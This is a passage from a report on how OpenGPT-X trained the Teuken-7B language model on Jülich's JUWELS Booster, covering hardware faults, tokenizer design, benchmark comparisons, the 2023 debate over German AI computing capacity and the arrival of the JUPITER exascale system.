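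The best way to split a model across GPUs depends on the machine. The benchmark ran on JURECA, Jülich's smaller system, and Penke and colleagues attribute the poor performance of tensor parallelism there to the lack of NVLink. On the Booster, which has NVLink, the team trained Teuken with two-way tensor parallelism and two-way pipeline parallelism (TP = 2, PP = 2). Each copy of the model then needs four GPUs, the number in a node, so a run on 1,024 GPUs has 256 copies.

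Splitting the model four ways still leaves 28 gigabytes per GPU, of which 21 hold optimizer data. The team also divided this data among the copies of the model, which reduces the 21 gigabytes to 1.3 when there are 16 copies. To save more memory, it discarded many activations and recomputed them when needed. In the JURECA tests, the GPUs ran out of memory without this recomputation.

### Faults and fixes

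OpenGPT-X began with Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training program from Nvidia and Microsoft that the international BigScience project had adapted. It later moved to Megatron-LM, which Nvidia maintained more actively. Penke and colleagues report that the time per training step fell by 75%, so the same GPUs did four times as much work. They credit Nvidia's optimised GPU code but do not break the figure down. A newer version of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one of the main operations in a language model, gained at most 8% in the JURECA tests, so that upgrade explains little of the speed-up. OpenGPT-X had to apply to GCS for computing time every year, and the speed-up probably helped it more than any extra time it could have been granted.

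Hardware faults were harder to deal with. On large jobs, InfiniBand adapters would briefly lose their connection, a problem known as link-flipping, and the training run would often hang or crash. Ali and colleagues saw more failures on more than 64 GPUs, and found that heavy traffic between GPUs could make a network port restart. The problem rarely showed up in small tests, as would be expected with fewer links. Even if each link failed only once a year, a job with 1,024 links would lose one about every nine hours, and one lost link can stop the whole job.

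JSC fitted the cables with ferrite beads, small magnetic rings that dampen electrical interference. The team also set the software to wait longer for a lost connection before giving up. These measures only partly solved the problem, so the job scripts saved a checkpoint of the training state at regular intervals and whenever the scheduler reported an error.

The bad links also made a software fault harder to find. Megatron-LM had a race condition, a bug that appears only when parallel processes finish in a certain order, and it crashed runs at seemingly random times. These crashes were easy to mistake for network failures. The team eventually worked around the bug by using fewer processor cores to load data.

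PyTorch, the software library underneath Megatron-LM, caused another problem. Its new program for starting jobs could not identify the Booster's network cards because the nodes' names did not follow the expected pattern. JSC wrote a fix, submitted it to PyTorch's developers and published a small tool for other users.

The 24-hour job limit was simpler to handle. Scripts submitted a chain of jobs, each of which waited for the previous one to end and then continued from its last checkpoint. The same chain restarted training after a hardware failure. Penke and colleagues do not say how much GPU time was lost to the interruptions.

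Storage also ran short. The project used about 800 terabytes of JSC's scratch space for temporary data and 15 terabytes of longer-term project space. It repeatedly reached its limits on volume and number of files, and had to delete data or apply for higher limits. A full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 100 gigabytes, so a long run with frequent checkpoints fills a disk quickly. Some of the data preparation ran on the Cluster, which is one of the few ways the modular design of JUWELS helped an AI project.

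### What went into Teuken-7B

OpenGPT-X released Teuken-7B version 0.4, trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 26 November 2024, and later published version 0.6, trained on 6 trillion. About 87% of the larger dataset comes from web pages and the rest from curated sources such as patents, financial texts and academic writing. English makes up 41.7%, and German, French and Spanish bring the total to about two thirds. The smallest languages have very small shares, such as 0.09% for Maltese, or roughly 5 billion tokens.

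To test how much the data mix matters, the team also trained two versions of the model in parallel between 2.85 and 3 trillion tokens, one on the usual multilingual mix and one on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. The FineWeb-Edu version scored 3% higher on average across 21 languages. This result is slightly at odds with the project's aim of using less English, but the tests may favour this kind of text because they are translated from English and include many exam questions.

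The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is the most distinctive part of Teuken. Its quality is measured by fertility, the number of tokens per word. A tokenizer designed mainly for English cuts a long German or Finnish word into many pieces, and the model must do a round of calculation for each piece. OpenGPT-X trained its tokenizer on equal numbers of documents in all 24 languages. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks*, a German text takes 22% more computing with Teuken's tokenizer than the same text in English does with Llama 3's. With Mistral's tokenizer, the increase is 148% for Hungarian and 449% for Greek. Fewer tokens per word also let more text fit within Teuken's limit of 4,096 tokens.

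The tokenizer achieves these savings with a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens. Storing a vector for each takes about a billion parameters, around a seventh of the model. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves et al., 2025), a report on a rival European model, reports similar fertility with 128,000 tokens, so Teuken's vocabulary was probably larger than it needed to be.

The team chose cautious training settings. In trial runs with a 2.6-billion-parameter model, a learning rate four times as high and a newer optimizer called Adan gave the best results. But Ali and colleagues kept Llama 2's learning rate and the standard optimizer, citing their "inexperience at training at this scale" and the risk that training might fail. This was reasonable given their limited allocation, but it may have reduced the model's quality somewhat.

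Ali and colleagues trained Teuken-7B on between 32 and 1,024 GPUs, using 812,321 GPU-hours in total. They print the figure as "812.321", but the point must be a German thousands separator, because 812 GPU-hours would be less than one hour on 1,024 GPUs. The total equals about nine days of the whole Booster and is lower than the 1.06 million GPU-hours of LAION's 2022 scaling study. A model as large as GPT-3, trained on the same data, would have needed about 25 times as much, or more than seven months of the entire machine. Fraunhofer IAIS puts the computing time for the whole project at about two million hours. If these are GPU-hours, more than half went into experiments and other work.

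### Test results

OpenGPT-X had common English tests translated by machine and used them to compare models in 21 languages. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and MMLU covers more than 50 school and university subjects. The table combines results from Ali and colleagues with those in OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4*. All the models were tuned to follow instructions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

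| Model | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken 0.6 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 |
| Salamandra 7B (Barcelona) | 54.3 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Teuken 0.4, commercial | 53.1 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B (France) | 52.7 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 |
| Pharia 7B (Aleph Alpha) | 41.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 36.6 |

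Version 0.6 has the best average, although it was trained on less than half as much text as Llama. Its lead comes from the smaller languages. It scored 55.9 against Llama's 53.8 in the 15 languages outside the six largest, but trailed in the six largest, with 59.8 against 62.3. In German, the two were almost level (58.8 and 59.1). The results leave out three of the 24 languages, Irish, Maltese and Croatian, because the machine translations were not good enough.

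Teuken's lead also came more from the final tuning than from the long training run on the Booster. Before tuning, Teuken 0.6 averaged 52.0, behind Llama's 54.8 and just behind Salamandra's 52.3. Tuning raised its TruthfulQA score by 12 points but barely changed its score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, where it remained 12 points behind Llama. OpenGPT-X advises against using the model for mathematics or programming.

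In a safety test using prompts that tend to provoke offensive answers, version 0.6 had a 7.6% probability of giving a toxic reply, compared with 17.3% for Llama. Ali and colleagues credit the tuning and an extra filter for adult content, which they applied to the last 2 trillion tokens.

Ali and colleagues left out models that had learned from the answers of larger ones because they considered the comparison unfair. This makes sense for judging a training method but is less helpful to someone choosing a model. Martins and colleagues included such models when they tested Teuken 0.4 against EuroLLM-9B, which a group led from Lisbon released two weeks after Teuken. They used OpenGPT-X's translated tests and added a translation test, scored from 0 to 100.

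| Model | ARC | MMLU | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 64.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 60.7 | 55.4 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| Salamandra 7B | 55.2 | 47.3 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Teuken 0.4, commercial | 53.8 | 40.1 | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 47.9 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 69.5 |

EuroLLM ranked first overall among the eight European models, and Teuken's two 0.4 versions ranked fifth and sixth. EuroLLM's developers ran the tests and did not include Teuken 0.6. But version 0.6 could not have closed the 15-point gap on MMLU, since it gained only about two points on that test in OpenGPT-X's own results. EuroLLM was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, as many as Teuken 0.4. Part of the difference may be due to EuroLLM's somewhat larger size and its developers' decision to save their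 best data for the end of training.

### Late, weaker and only partly open

When Teuken came out, ChatGPT was two years old and companies could already choose from several good open models. Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, saw no strong case for using Teuken because other downloadable models performed better, including in multilingual use. Jitsev works at JSC, which helped train Teuken.

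Their main complaint was about openness. OpenGPT-X had published the model's parameters but not the full training data, and some of the listed sources had dead links or required a University of Zurich account. They also found no repository with the training code, although Thomas Wächter of Telekom MMS had said on the podcast that the whole training process was open source. Penke and colleagues did publish an example job script, which helps other Booster users but is not nearly enough to reproduce the model.

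Flores-Herr said on the podcast that a model of this size cannot match GPT-4 but is good enough for many uses. A company can run it on its own servers and keep control of its data. He thought benchmarks give only a first indication of how well a model suits a particular task. He pointed to more than 60,000 downloads within a few weeks, when he had expected 600 or 700. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, has since shown 898 downloads in a month for the commercial version, so much of the early interest seems to have been curiosity.

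Data control is a reason to choose Teuken over ChatGPT, but not over Llama or Mistral, which companies can also run themselves. Teuken's advantages were its efficient tokenizer and its results in smaller languages. Businesses could not make full use of them, because OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* restricts the better version to non-commercial use. The commercial version, 0.4, scored below Llama and Salamandra.

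Other European projects have since released larger models. *Apertus*, from the Swiss AI Initiative, has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents a model with 22.6 billion parameters that covers 35 languages and accepts 32,768 tokens at once, eight times Teuken's limit. Its developers also released their web training data and code. They compared the model with Apertus, Mistral and several American and Chinese models, but not with Teuken. The Open Source AI Index's June 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, has Apertus and EuroLLM above Teuken, and Salamandra and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 below it.

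## The arrival of JUPITER and the limits of JUWELS for AI, 2023–2026

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, industry associations and AI researchers in Germany began to argue that public computers could not support large AI models. They thought the machines were too small and that access was too slow or closed to companies. JUWELS, then the largest scientific computer in Germany, was the obvious machine to test this claim against.

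### The 2023 calls for a dedicated AI computer

The KI Bundesverband (2023), Germany's AI industry association, published a feasibility study on 24 January 2023. The economics ministry, which was also funding OpenGPT-X, had commissioned it from the association's Large European AI Models (LEAM) initiative. The association reported that about 75% of large AI models were American and 15% Chinese, and warned that German companies feared serious disadvantages because they lacked full access to these models.

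LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023) argues that Germany must be able to train large models itself and offer them openly to corporations, mid-sized firms and start-ups. According to The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure*, the study proposed a high-performance computing centre built for AI. A summary by the internet industry association eco, *Feasibility Study Determines Prerequisites for AI Applications Such as Chatbots in Germany* (2023), reports that Germany lacks "sufficient computing infrastructures" as well as open models and training data. It also reports that 71% of AI companies were concentrating on developing or using language models. This figure shows demand for the models, but it is weak evidence of how large a computer Germany needed, since most companies that use a language model never train one from scratch.

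The association returned to the subject in August 2023, when the research ministry was drawing up an AI action plan. In *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023), it asked for computers that start-ups and smaller firms could also use. The request was reasonable in the case of JUWELS, because GCS had opened the Booster to universities and publicly funded institutes.

In 2023, LAION petitioned the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a joint public facility with at least 100,000 AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), about 27 times as many as the Booster has. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) compares the proposed facility to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it under the oversight of elected institutions, and it would be used to train open models that researchers and small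 companies could adapt. It would also have AI safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. LAION presented this as a better answer to the risks of AI than the pause in development that others had just proposed. The petition ran on the website openPetition from 29 March to 28 June and collected 3,627 signatures, but openPetition notes that the organisers did not submit it.

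LAION did not discuss existing public machines in the petition, although it had trained many of its models on one. Its main concern was speed, and heise online's *Open-source AI* describes the aim as producing open copies of models as powerful as GPT-4 as quickly as possible. LAION's founder Christoph Schuhmann told Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, that the proposed machine would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. He wanted a board of professors, open-source researchers and business representatives to decide quickly who could use it, subject only to "basic security checks". GCS, by contrast, invites proposals twice a year and sends them to scientific reviewers.

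Other organisations supported the general idea. Alek Tarkowski argued in Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) that Europe should build public AI capacity as well as regulate companies. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a statement by the European AI research network ELLIS, put the cost of operating a supercomputer that runs GPT-4 at well above €1 billion. *CERN for AI*, a later proposal by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, concluded that competing in large general-purpose models would cost more than any single European government or company could invest.

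### The case for shared machines

LAION's experience with the Booster was fairly good. Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023), an interview with Jitsev published a week after the petition began, calls the Booster "ideally designed" for training models like LAION's. It also warns that even fairly small pre-training runs can quickly need 300,000 GPU-hours, or more than 34 years on a single GPU. The whole Booster can supply that in a little over three days.

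The main argument for sharing a machine is that an AI project typically needs a great many GPUs for a few weeks and far fewer while its staff prepare data or study results, so other scientists can use the GPUs in between. A dedicated AI machine is only worth building if there is a steady supply of large training runs, and it was not obvious in 2023 that Germany had enough teams to provide one. Researchers on the Booster also got free computing time, and JSC's staff helped them with faulty links and software bugs. A new AI centre would have had to hire people with the same skills.

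The record of OpenGPT-X also suggests that the size of the machine did not limit the project. If its two million hours of computing were GPU-hours, they equal about 22 days of the full Booster, or 2% of its capacity over the project's 39 months. GCS could have given it several times as much without buying more GPUs, but other sciences would have received less computing time.

Projects can also receive much larger awards on shared machines than OpenGPT-X did. In 2024, EuroHPC, the European partnership that owns LUMI, gave Fraunhofer IAIS and AI Sweden 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. They planned to train multilingual language models there for a year from the end of May, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *8,8 Millionen GPU-Stunden für große Sprachmodelle*. The award was almost eleven times the GPU-hours that Teuken-7B took, and it was on newer chips.

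But the grant came more than a year after GPT-4. Scientific review works well for projects whose aims will still make sense in twelve months, but the aims of language model projects in 2023 often became outdated sooner. It also suits companies poorly, because they may not want to describe their plans to reviewers or wait for the next call. The complaint about access seems stronger than the complaint about size, at least for models as small as Teuken, though size matters a great deal for larger models.

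### How much training the Booster can do

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much work again, which brings the total to six operations. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those.

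The Booster's combined FP16 peak is 1.17 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% of the peak, the whole machine does about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, like Teuken 0.6, takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations,

or about six days.

Teuken's actual training took the equivalent of nine days, which works out at about 28% of the peak. Part of the gap between this and 40% arises because OpenGPT-X discarded activations and recomputed them to save memory, and the rule does not count that extra work. So 40% is slightly optimistic for the Booster, and the table shows both speeds.

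| Operations | Example | Whole Booster at 40% of peak | Whole Booster at Teuken's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^23 | Teuken 0.6 | 6 days | 9 days |
| 10^25 | threshold in the EU's AI Act | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10^26 | threshold in California's SB 53 | nearly 7 years | nearly 10 years |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, half the California threshold, would occupy the whole Booster for more than three years.

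No single project gets the whole Booster for that long. A project with 2% of the Booster's time, the level at which GCS classes a project as large-scale, could do about 3 × 10^23 operations a year at 40% of peak, roughly enough to train Teuken once. A run of 10^25 operations would take two thirds of the machine for a year, which GCS could hardly justify to its other users. The normal queue also limits a job to 756 of the 936 nodes, so the run would take ten months instead of eight.

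Faults would add to this. If each network link failed once a year, a job on all 3,744 GPUs would lose a link about every two hours and twenty minutes. If each failure meant half an hour of lost work and restarting, the run would waste about a fifth of its time. OpenGPT-X's experience with link-flipping suggests that this failure rate is plausible.

Memory also limits how efficiently the Booster can train large models. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model as large as GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes for its training state, which would fill 70 of the Booster's GPUs before storing any activations. The machine has enough memory in total, but the program must split each copy of the model over at least 18 nodes. Much of the traffic between the parts then goes through the network adapters, which are slower than NVLink, so training is likely to reach a smaller share of the GPUs' peak speed.

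The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenGPT-X apparently spent more than half its computing time on experiments and other work, so a realistic estimate of the computing time needed to develop a model on the Booster is at least twice the figure in the table.

### From JUWELS to JUPITER

JSC was already preparing a much larger computer when the 2023 debate began. According to a timeline Thomas Lippert and colleagues presented in June 2025, JSC applied in February 2022 to host Europe's first exascale machine and was selected in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Procurement began on 16 January 2023, eight days before the LEAM study came out, and the contract followed in October.

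JUPITER (Joint Undertaking Pioneer for Innovative and Transformative Exascale Research) has the same modular design as JUWELS, but this time JSC installed the Booster first and left the CPU-based Cluster for later. This order makes sense because nearly all of JUPITER's speed comes from its GPUs.

JUWELS also influenced the choice of hardware for JUPITER. JSC included the OpenGPT-X training workload in the procurement tests, so language models were a factor in the purchase from the start, unlike with the JUWELS Booster in 2020. On this workload, Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with an H100 GPU, was about twice as fast as an A100.

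JUPITER has about 6,000 nodes, each with four GH200s. The figures below come from von St. Vieth, the TOP500 and JSC's description of JUWELS.

| | JUWELS Booster | JUPITER Booster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,744 | about 24,000 |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB (about 90 usable) |
| Link between GPUs in a node, each way | 100 GB/s | 150 GB/s |
| Network speed per GPU | 200 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s |
| Linpack speed | 44.1 petaflop/s | 1,000 petaflop/s |
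| Power during Linpack | 1.8 MW | 15.8 MW |

The larger memory removes one of OpenGPT-X's main difficulties. If 16 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model share the optimizer data, each copy needs about 33 gigabytes plus its activations. That leaves very little room on a 40-gigabyte A100 but plenty on a GH200, so a team could go back to simple data parallelism. Storage should also be less of a problem, since OpenGPT-X's 800 terabytes of temporary data would take up about 4% of JUPITER's 21 petabytes of flash storage. However, the network speed per GPU has not changed, so a chip that computes twice as fast will spend a larger share of its time waiting unless the program communicates less.

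JUPITER is about 23 times as fast as the JUWELS Booster on Linpack but only about 13 times as fast for AI training, with 24,000 chips that each train twice as fast as an A100. At that rate, all of JUPITER could do 10^25 operations in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. For the same reason, its energy savings are probably smaller in training than on Linpack. For Linpack, heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* (2025) gives 63.3 gigaflop/s per watt, two and a half times the Booster's figure.

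Programs that can train at 8-bit precision (FP8), which the A100 does not support, may do better. heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* reports an expected performance of more than 70 exaflop/s in this format, while Lippert and colleagues list more than 40. The higher figure may apply only when the chips can skip zeros, as Jülich's figure of 2.5 exaflop/s for the JUWELS Booster probably does.

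JSC started up JUPITER in stages. In November 2024 it finished JETI, a first section with a twelfth of JUPITER's planned computing power. Eviden's *New JUPITER module strengthens leading position of Europe’s upcoming Exascale Supercomputer* (2024) reports that JETI was twice as fast as the JUWELS Booster, until then the fastest computer in Germany. By June 2025 a larger part of JUPITER had reached 793 petaflop/s and fourth place in the TOP500, according to heise online's *Jupiter Booster* (2025). The official inauguration followed in September.

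Two months later JUPITER reached exactly one exaflop/s. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) again ranks it fourth and lists it as the first exascale system outside the United States. A Chinese machine, LineShine, overtook it in June 2026, and TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* still places JUPITER fifth in November. It remained the fastest in Europe and, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*, was the most energy-efficient exascale system. These rankings are of little use for comparing JUPITER with commercial AI computers, because companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta do not submit theirs.

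### JUPITER's AI Factory

JUPITER only partly meets the demands made in 2023. It has about a quarter of the accelerators that LAION wanted. In a 2024 presentation, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre put its total cost at €500 million, split equally between EuroHPC and Germany. That is at most about half of Schuhmann's lowest estimate. JUPITER is also still a shared science computer. GCS awards half of its computing time free of charge through peer review, and EuroHPC awards the other half in a similar way.

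Access for companies has changed more. The JUPITER AI Factory, a support centre for AI users, is open to start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, larger industrial companies, researchers and the public sector, according to Fraunhofer's *Europe’s AI Booster*. It offers them time on JUPITER, training, individual advice and help with preparing data and improving their programs. This support could be as useful to a small company as the GPUs, given how much trouble OpenGPT-X had with software and network faults even with JSC as a partner. In 2026 the AI Factory began working with Nvidia's start-up programme, Inception, to expand its services, as Jülich announced in *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs*.

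EuroHPC, the federal research ministry and two German states are spending €55 million on the AI Factory, heise online reports. The plans include another JUPITER module, JARVIS, for inference, which means running finished models. Companies would use it through a cloud service. Training runs can wait in a batch queue like the one on JUWELS, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds.

Time on JUPITER is still scarce. Fraunhofer IAIS's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025) reports that only ten teams won access in a nationwide competition. One was a University of Bonn group led by Jürgen Gall, which works on computer vision, robotics and generative AI. GCS now includes AI in its regular programme. Scientific Computing World's *Gauss Centre opens call for large-scale supercomputing projects* reports that Call 36 offers time at all three national centres for AI and data-intensive research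 as well as simulation.

### The end of the Cluster

JSC shut down the JUWELS Cluster on 5 November 2026, as it announced in *Farewell, JUWELS Cluster!* (2026). The Cluster had run for a little over eight years. Its retirement matters little for AI training, which never depended on it, but projects that prepared their data there, as OpenGPT-X sometimes did, now have to do so elsewhere.

The announcement concerned only the Cluster, and it is unclear how long JSC will keep the Booster. TOP500's *Forschungszentrum Juelich (FZJ)* shows the Booster falling from 13th place in June 2023 to 33rd in November 2024 and 64th in November 2026. The last list, published in the month of the Cluster's shutdown, is weak evidence that the Booster was still running, because it repeats a speed that JSC measured in 2020.

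The Booster has aged less in some respects than its Linpack rank suggests. In June 2026 it was 58th on Linpack but 15th on HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data (TOP500, 2026). The HPCG rank somewhat overstates its standing, because JUPITER and several other faster machines have no HPCG result. For AI, its 40 gigabytes of memory per GPU are probably a bigger handicap than its speed. It would still be useful for models of Teuken's size and for the many small runs behind a scaling study.

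The last large AI projects known to have used the Booster are OpenGPT-X, which ended in March 2025, and LAION's comparison of CLIP and MaMMUT, published the same year. It is less clear which AI projects ran on the Booster in 2026.
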